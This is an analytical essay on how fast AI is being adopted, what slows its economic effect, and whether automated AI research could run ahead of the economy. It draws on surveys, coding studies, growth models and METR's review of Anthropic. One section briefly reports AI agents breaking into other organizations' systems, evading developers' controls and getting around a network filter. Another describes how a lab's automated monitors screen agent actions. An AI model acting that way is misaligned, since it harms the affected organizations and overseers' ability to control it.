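| American workers, for their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| Businesses in Ramp's spending data | January 2026 | 46.6% |
| American adults, outside work | November 2025 | 50% |
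| American firms, according to their executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% |

Employers have predicted their own adoption of AI well. In the winter of 2025–26, they expected 22% of firms to be using AI within six months, and the two surveys in July found 21.5% and 21.8%. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that their expectations for the first half of 2025 were also about right. Firms usually take months to adopt AI once they plan to, so they have a good idea of whether they will be using it six months later. Experts were much less accurate when they forecast AI models' test scores.

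### Why use spreads faster than reorganization

Anyone with a phone can start using a chatbot within a minute without asking permission, but changing how a company works takes the agreement of many people. Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company uses a chatbot to draft a letter in 5 minutes instead of 30. If her manager signs letters only on Tuesdays and Fridays, the customer gets it no sooner. The 25 minutes saved help the company only if she has other work to do. To gain more, the company would have to decide who is responsible for mistakes and let her send some letters without a signature. The factory owners who replaced one steam engine with one large electric motor also took the easy gain first.

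Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had completed its training programme. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of them used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86% of the users relied on standalone chatbots, while 18% used agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Nearly three-quarters paid nothing or less than $100 a month. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably more eager than most, but the nationally representative Census data also show shallow use. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

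Households also mostly use AI for small tasks. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports a June 2025 Census survey in which 35.1% of adults said someone in their household had used AI to look for information, and 4.5% said someone had used it instead of hiring a person.

In the four-country survey, @IT reports, 89% of executives said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the previous three years. Klement's *High hopes* puts the average gain at about 0.3% and the gain executives expected over the next three years at 1.4%. Executives may not be able to tell how much AI has affected productivity, and the survey closed in January 2026, before many firms had tried capable agents. Still, the gain they expected over three years is a small fraction of one year of explosive growth.

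### From code to finished software

Programming is a good place to look for evidence that AI has raised output, because code is text and a computer can test much of it immediately. Programmers save their changes in batches called commits, submit groups of changes for colleagues to check in a pull request, and eventually package a version of the program as a release.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Matching within the same year would have been less reliable, because some apparent non-users might have been using AI privately. They then compared how the two developers' output changed over the next 30 weeks.

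Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised the number of commits by about 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. But programmers worked on only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a chain of bottlenecks running from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. At each stage people have to do something with what the previous stage produced. The best fit to the data for code-completion tools had an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage. With those values, if the previous stage's output is multiplied by X and people work as before, the next stage's output is multiplied by

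Y = (0.75/X³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Code completion multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula predicts that a developer will change 1.54 times as many files, and the measured figure was 1.51. Applying the formula four more times gives a 9% rise in releases, against a measured 10%. If AI wrote unlimited code for free, the first term would vanish, but developers would still change only 1.59 times as many files, and releases would rise by 9.5%. According to this model, the tools of 2022 had already produced nearly all the extra releases that faster code-writing could produce by itself.

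Newer tools have passed that ceiling, so a bottleneck in one generation of tools may not exist in the next. Agents that work alongside programmers raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must also have helped with the later stages. Most of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose users' releases rose by 29%. The estimates for users of two rival tools were close to zero and very uncertain. The 30% figure for all tools together leaves out any effect of unattended agents on releases, which the study couldn't measure.

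The study can't show how much software users benefit, because a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one release. The comparison of releases also leaves out most developers, because they had published none in the weeks before they adopted AI. People may also adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found that its adopters were still making 23% more commits at the end of the period. That is well below the figure for AI agents, but it suggests the largest estimates are slightly too high.

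New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces studied for apps and other software, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. Neither the marketplaces nor GitHub's public pages cover much of the software that companies write for themselves.

### One company's attempt to double its output

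In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the tenth month after the announcement, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

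He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By this method, AI multiplied output by about 1.46, and the rest of the increase came from changes that affected everyone. Output rose about 12% when developers first adopted AI and rose further as they kept using it. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. Pull requests also got larger, so developers probably did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

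The company was close to a best case, since it sold software, didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. A count of pull requests doesn't measure whether customers got anything they wanted.

Much of the extra work fell on the people who reviewed the code. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically grew from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes afterwards, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, although this measure could easily miss slower damage.

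When human checkers are the bottleneck, as in the model, companies have a strong reason to work around them, and this company did so within months. Slow review had given its engineers time to read one another's code, but when review threatened the company's target, it gave up much of that reading. This weakens the hope that friction will keep technology understandable, because managers can remove this kind of friction whenever they choose.

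*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public AI projects from 224 organizations, people reviewed less than 30% of the pull requests from developers who ran fleets of agents, down from about 50% for the same group in early 2024. For AI-written pull requests in general, the gap in review was only about 8 percentage points, and it disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Review is also an imperfect measure of understanding, because a reviewer can approve code without reading it and an author can understand code that nobody else has checked.

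### Export controls and separate suppliers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If this deliberate fragmentation slowed AI as a whole, it should affect the leading laboratories, but there is little sign that it does. Chips that can't be sold to China can be sold to other buyers. In August 2026, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, forecast revenue of $108 billion for a single quarter while assuming no data-centre sales in China, as HotHardware reported.

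Chinese developers have probably been slowed. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with a score of 58. The Chinese company Xiaomi said its best open model scored 46.3, ahead of its Chinese rivals. Chips alone can't explain the gap, because American companies also have far more money to spend. The gap is also too small to suggest that China is no longer competing.

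The split may have helped AI to spread. Xiaomi and several other Chinese companies let anyone download their models, which gives an alternative to firms in countries like Brazil or Kenya that can't afford an American service or don't trust one. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 million commits by about 160,000 programmers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, whose lead over other countries was shrinking. It estimated that this use of AI raised code contributions by only 3.6%. Export controls have therefore probably slowed progress in AI capability in China but not at the frontier, and they haven't stopped other countries from catching up in adoption. Nobody has isolated the controls' effect on economic output.

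### Young workers, data centres and pauses

In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement", and most employers surveyed also reported no effect on jobs. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce. In the four-country survey, more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment between 2023 and 2025.

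These findings fit together if firms are hiring fewer people rather than laying off current staff. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. A hiring freeze mainly affects people looking for a first job. Other causes, such as a general slump in hiring by technology companies, could account for some of the gap.

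Jobs lost to AI slow its spread only if people respond by resisting it. The farm labourers of 1830 knew which machines had taken their winter work and where to find them, but a graduate who can't find work can't be sure that AI is the reason and has no workplace in which to strike. So far, adoption has continued to rise while young workers' job prospects have worsened. In the longer term, human understanding may also suffer, because experienced reviewers start out as junior programmers, and reviewers are already the scarce input at companies like the one He and colleagues studied.

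Texas has paused approvals of data centres, a physical input that AI needs. Existing data centres can still run, however, and companies can build in other states or abroad. The pause would limit computing power only after projects already under way were finished, and the effect would be small unless other places did the same. It's too early to see any effect on capability, and adoption is less at risk because most firms use computing power that is already in place.

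The pauses at the AI companies directly affected capability. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped part of its latest models' training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after another incident in which an agent got around a network filter, OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

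The developers themselves imposed these pauses, after their agents had broken into other organizations' systems or evaded the developers' controls. Critics of the singularity had mostly expected resistance from voters, unions or regulators. The pauses delayed some training by weeks and one release by longer, but visible progress continued. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results in October, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. The pauses also had no obvious effect on adoption, since employers could go on using the models they already had. The share of American employers using AI rose from 22.4% in early August to 24.6% in early October.

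### Connecting AI to old systems

The best measurement of how much old systems limit the gains from AI comes from the company with the doubling target. He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The older collections included a core that programmers began in 2012. Age may not be the only reason for the difference, since the newer collections also used more modern programming languages, but the engineers, tools and target were the same in both.

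Old systems are hard to use with AI partly because somebody has to connect them. If 20 AI applications each need a separate connection to 50 databases and programs, programmers must write 1,000 connections. With a shared standard, each application, database and program needs only one, for a total of 70. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard of this kind, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. The St. Louis Fed now offers a connector that uses it for its database of economic statistics. The main AI developers settled on a common standard in months, before any of them had much to lose by giving up a rival one, whereas the Australian railways waited decades for an agreement between two governments.

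A shared connector doesn't fix problems in the systems it connects. If the sales department counts every past buyer as a customer and the accounts department counts only those with an open account, an agent connected to both will find two different customer counts. Someone also has to decide which records the agent may read and which it may change. Many firms avoid these problems by waiting for their software suppliers to add AI features. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 54% of AI users relied on AI features inside software they already had, and only 12% used custom-built tools.

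Old systems have hardly slowed AI capability, because developers can train and test their models on any code they choose. They also haven't done much to slow simple adoption, since a chatbot works without being connected to anything. They mostly delay the economic effect, which depends on AI doing work inside the systems that companies run. How long that delay lasts will depend partly on how good agents become at rewriting old code. The 12% gain suggests that they were still not much help with this in early 2026.

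## Whether AI research can speed up ahead of the economy

A laboratory that builds AI can immediately use its newest model to help develop the next one, without waiting for hospitals, regulators or insurance companies to adopt it. The main reply to the friction argument is that this feedback loop could run for years inside a few companies before AI is widely adopted elsewhere. If so, the slow spread of AI through other businesses is poor evidence about how fast the technology will improve.

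### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single project might take a machine from modest to far beyond human ability within weeks by having it rewrite its own design. He compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away while each splitting atom set off, on average, slightly fewer than one other, but when that average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled about every two minutes.

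Hanson asked why no company had already done this with ordinary tools. He imagined a firm called UberTool, whose tools were so good at making better tools that it secretly overtook the rest of the world. Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer, tried something similar in the 1960s by building tools to help his team build better ones, but he didn't take over the economy. Hanson argued that this was because a firm makes only a tiny part of what it needs and benefits mostly from improvements others make. He therefore expected many groups to improve AI while trading with one another, so that the whole economy would speed up together.

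Each man was partly right about the industry that followed. A few companies lead it, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but they depend on outside suppliers for chips, electricity and data.

### A model of the loop

Economists have since made the dispute quantitative. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered whether AI systems could improve AI software at a runaway pace without more chips. They thought the evidence suggested that this feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

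A simple version of the model has one equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that A doubles when a given ability takes half as much computing power. Let R be the research input, and k a constant that sets the units. Then

dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^φ.

The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. At 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. At 0.5, each doubling of A in a laboratory with a fixed staff cuts A's growth rate by 29%, since people tend to find the easy ideas first.

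Automation changes R. If AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = k · A^(λ+φ),

and progress accelerates if λ + φ is more than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, that factor is 0.93. If the first doubling takes six months, all the later ones together fit into a finite time, and A becomes infinite after 6 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 90 months, or about 7.5 years. With λ = 0.4, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last.

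| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 11 months |
| Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient | 3.7 years | 7 years |
| Time until it is a million times as efficient | 5.6 years | 21 years |
| Time until it is infinitely efficient | 7.5 years | Never |

After one year, the two laboratories would have completed 2.1 and 1.9 doublings, a gap so small that early measurements could easily misjudge whether either one's feedback loop can sustain itself. The slower laboratory would still improve its software a thousandfold in seven years. Even a loop that can't sustain itself may therefore move faster than most institutions can adapt.

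Real software must have some limit, and the later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes one. For the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is, Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2, the same as in the first column. They guessed that, once AI could do all AI research, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. The range for the ratio extends well below 1, so their assumptions also allow the loop to fizzle out.

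### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that believers in an intelligence explosion haven't justified the growth they expect. One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

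A feedback loop could still sustain itself despite that figure. In those four decades, the number of components on a chip doubled about 20 times while the research effort doubled only about four times, so λ/(1 − φ) in the model would be about 5. If the chips themselves had done the research, and research effort had grown in proportion to their power, chip progress would have kept accelerating even though ideas were getting harder to find. Diminishing returns prevent a fixed number of researchers from sustaining exponential progress, but a laboratory could keep adding AI researchers.

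Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs, for example, gain a roughly fixed number of Elo points from each doubling of computing power, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in their ratings. But this result depends on the scale, because every 400 Elo points between two players multiply the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. Measured by that ratio, the same program improves exponentially. The feedback loop depends on how much more research a better machine gets done, which chess ratings don't measure.

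One experiment did find that AI agents ran into diminishing returns. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that a person now needed about 16 hours to make it another 1% faster. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, then started from the March 2026 record and made only small contributions.

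Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, clearing the low branches quickly and then having little left to do. But the runaway argument is about a robot that uses the apples to grow taller, and a test of existing models on one small task can't measure that.

### Experiments and computing power

A laboratory can copy an AI researcher much more easily than it can get the chips for that researcher's experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went on experiments. If experiments limit how fast research moves, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips.

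Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. They respond similarly to the objection that training a new system from scratch takes months, arguing that more efficient training is also faster.

This works only if researchers can learn what they need from small models. Small experiments won't help much if the useful lessons come from models as large as the current best ones, and those keep getting larger. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity of substitution between the two was about 2.6 in their basic analysis, but close to zero when they allowed for the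 growing size of the leading models.

The bottleneck formula used earlier for the whole economy can also be applied to AI research, with equal weight on researchers and computing power. With 100 times as many researchers using the same chips, the formula gives about 35 times as much research at an elasticity of 2.6 and no increase at an elasticity of zero. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these estimates inconclusive.

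Training could also hold back the loop. There is evidence that many of the past gains in algorithms paid off mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

C = min(A, T) · T,

where C is the ability of the AI and T is the computing power for training it. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises C from 10 to 100. Raising A from 10 to a million then adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. But laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. With no new chips, they might look for a different kind.

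### What a laboratory needs from outside

AI research needs chips, so it still faces ordinary economic friction. Chip factories and power lines take years to build, and neighbours can object to data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Laboratories also need money. Investors currently supply most of it, which allows a company to grow faster than its sales. If they stopped investing, the company would depend on revenue, and therefore on how quickly customers adopted its products. But as its revenue grew, it could still buy more chips, even if the wider economy had hardly changed.

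The need for data could also tie AI research to the economy. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody can get good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that slow interaction with the real world is the only source. For example, a machine could not become a superhuman hospital manager inside a data centre, because hospitals would first have to let it try. If this is right, Max More's slow human partners would delay what a machine can learn as well as what it can change. The argument is much weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can set many of the problems and check the answers. AI research is somewhere between these fields and hospital management.

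### What the companies report

Most of the evidence that the loop has started comes from the companies running it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and by April 2026 the Mythos Preview model did so 64% of the time.

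In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. No area had reached AL5. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to assign the ratings.

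The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have been only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up was cautious at first. Its August risk report described AI-assisted research as significantly faster than research without AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

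In an OpenAI chart that Willison posted, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The researchers evidently found the agents useful, but spending can rise without producing more research.

### An outside assessment

Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result was that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This rate is based on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

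METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) expressed confidence that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, before the August report.

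*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Many of the tests also had clear answers, so the same acceleration may not have occurred in less orderly work.

Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026)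 notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. That gives Anthropic an obvious interest in appearing to accelerate. But in May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for not adequately supporting its reassuring conclusion about automated research.

If the estimate is right, research may have sped up much more than twofold. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI assistance speeds up only the research, while progress also depends on computing power and data. Suppose that half of the earlier progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If computing power contributed as much as before, algorithms would have to contribute three times as much to double the total. This makes AI's effect on research look larger, but it also means that a laboratory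 needs a very large gain in research for a moderate gain in progress.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI could make research twice as fast once without starting a runaway. For that, each improvement in AI has to bring enough extra research to make the next improvement come faster. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three numbers, which has to exceed 1:

- the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows;
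- the proportional increase in research effort from a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of points on the index that a given proportional improvement in algorithms adds.

They set the first number to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They estimated the third at about 6.5 from Epoch AI's data. The second therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

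To see how close the companies are to a self-sustaining loop, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early coding agents had no clear benefit, but Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. The economists think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but think it was getting stronger. Arjun Ramani, who had collected reasons to doubt transformative AI in 2023, is one of the paper's nine economists.

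The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Another estimate they cite is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With that figure, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. If the staff were really only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% a point, below both thresholds.

Newer self-reports are higher. In the informal polls that METR used, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If those reports are accurate, the increase would pass the 15% threshold as long as the new model scored less than about five points above Mythos 5. But people are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them, and their work is only one input to research. So the polls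 are better evidence that the loop is strengthening than that it has passed the threshold.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is much more sceptical. Using Cunningham and colleagues' model, he concluded that the loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different inputs. Naam also cited OpenAI's data as evidence that the loop is weak, arguing that the company's models had made little progress on tasks from its real research even as their benchmark scores rose.

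Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration in September, but he was relying on public information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) observes that the public models alone are consistent with a steady rate of progress, apart from a jump at Mythos. The faster trend becomes clear only when the unreleased models that METR saw are included. METR's result weakens Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating, but it doesn't refute his claim about the loop, since research can accelerate for a while without running away.

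### A fast laboratory in a slow economy

AI research could speed up in a self-reinforcing loop without the economy speeding up too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. The loop needs only the narrow abilities, which they expect to improve first in work that a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics. A laboratory could then produce many proofs while its models remained mediocre at running a hospital ward.

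The same distinction could make runaway progress temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would be only twice as efficient as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They add that it could spread if a narrow system working on benchmarks discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with nearly everything.

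People inside the laboratories could lose track of the research long before it affected the economy. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out, and another automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those reached a person.

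People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 30 November. So they can know what the agents are trying to do, and whether the next model scores higher, without following most of the work in between. Slow adoption may give customers time to learn what a model does, but it doesn't give the laboratory's staff more time to understand how the agents built it.

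## How forecasters allow for slow adoption

Two long forecasts published in April 2025 treat slow adoption in opposite ways. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, predicts that within a decade superhuman AI will have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group that keeps revising the forecast.

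The forecasts behind *AI 2027* were less certain than its title suggests. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match the best human experts, but their median estimates were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for two of the others.

### Two chains of cause and effect

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out in order:

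1. Invention: researchers find new methods, such as a better way to train a model.
2. Innovation: companies turn the methods into products.
3. Adoption: people and firms start to use the products.
4. Diffusion: organizations, laws and habits change to suit them.

"Diffusion" is narrower here than in ordinary use, where it covers adoption too. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of legal research. A new language model is an invention, and a research tool that runs on it is an innovation. Adoption happens as lawyers try the tool and learn which of its answers to distrust. For diffusion, firms may have to change how they bill, since few clients will pay for ten hours of reading if the tool does it in ten minutes.

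Developers also learn from users what to fix, so the next invention has to wait until people have used the last product. The company Waymo took about 20 years to develop its self-driving cars because engineers had to test each version on real roads. AlphaZero, by contrast, became better at chess than any person after three hours of playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important work to be more like driving than chess.

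Kokotajlo and his co-authors have a different chain:

1. AI takes over programming at a leading laboratory.
2. AI takes over the rest of the research, and progress accelerates sharply.
3. About a year after the first step, the laboratory has a superintelligence.
4. Laboratories, governments and armed forces use it, and it helps them to remove other obstacles, such as red tape.
5. Robots and new factories spread through the rest of the economy.

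The two accounts differ on the second step of this chain. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI will do much of the programming, but they think research will soon need lessons that come only from wide use.

| | Narayanan and Kapoor | Authors of *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Can a laboratory build AI as able as the best people without wide use outside? | No | Probably |
| Who sets the pace of adoption? | Organizations that answer for mistakes | The most aggressive users |
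| Can better AI remove the delays? | Mostly not, because they lie outside the AI | Yes, once it is superhuman |
| When does the economy change radically? | Over decades | Soon after AI automates research |

### The exchange between the two groups

In July 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed the four-stage account at several points. Narayanan and Kapoor had relied partly on risky decisions that institutions make with software, such as predicting which patients will develop sepsis. One widely used sepsis tool missed two-thirds of cases, and hospitals and courts often still prefer statistical methods that are decades old. AI Futures Project replied that such institutions are the slowest users and that doctors had started asking chatbots without waiting for their hospitals, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

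In September, Narayanan and Kapoor answered critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They pointed to an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two percentages come from different surveys with different questions, and neither measures how many treatments changed.

Their reply also distinguished deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which changes what people do. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. OpenAI then removed much of the delay with one update. GPT-5 chose the type of model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. A company can quickly remove friction caused by an awkward menu, but not friction caused by a law or a professional duty.

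The groups also disagreed about how much experience a machine needs. AI Futures Project observed that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so two decades of road trials can't be inherently necessary. The comparison understates the experience that driving takes, because a teenager has already spent some sixteen years learning how people and objects move. Still, the dispute depends on whether future machines will learn from as few examples as people do. If they do, ordinary use will quickly supply enough lessons, and the backward part of the four-stage chain will delay research much less.

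*AI as Normal Technology* barely discusses AI that improves itself, which surprised critics whose whole forecast depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a machine can't overcome obstacles outside itself by improving its own design, but added in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself. In the same reply, they wrote that a new breakthrough shouldn't make readers more sceptical of their views. The two statements are consistent only if most breakthroughs provide little evidence about self-improvement, which is harder to argue when the breakthrough is in AI research.

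Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The early years could look the same whether or not AI is like them.

### What both groups expect

The two groups confirmed this overlap themselves in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Both people who wrote one forecast and three who wrote the other worked on the paper together. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none.

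Their joint statement relies on a milestone they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and so can do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, all five authors expect AI to behave like a normal technology, with industries slowly handing over tasks as they come to trust it. They also agree that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, the world will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

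All five expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about discovery already looks wrong if mathematics counts as science, because OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof ten months after the statement appeared. The prediction about jobs still looks sound. Both groups therefore underestimated what AI could do, but so far they have not underestimated its effect on employment.

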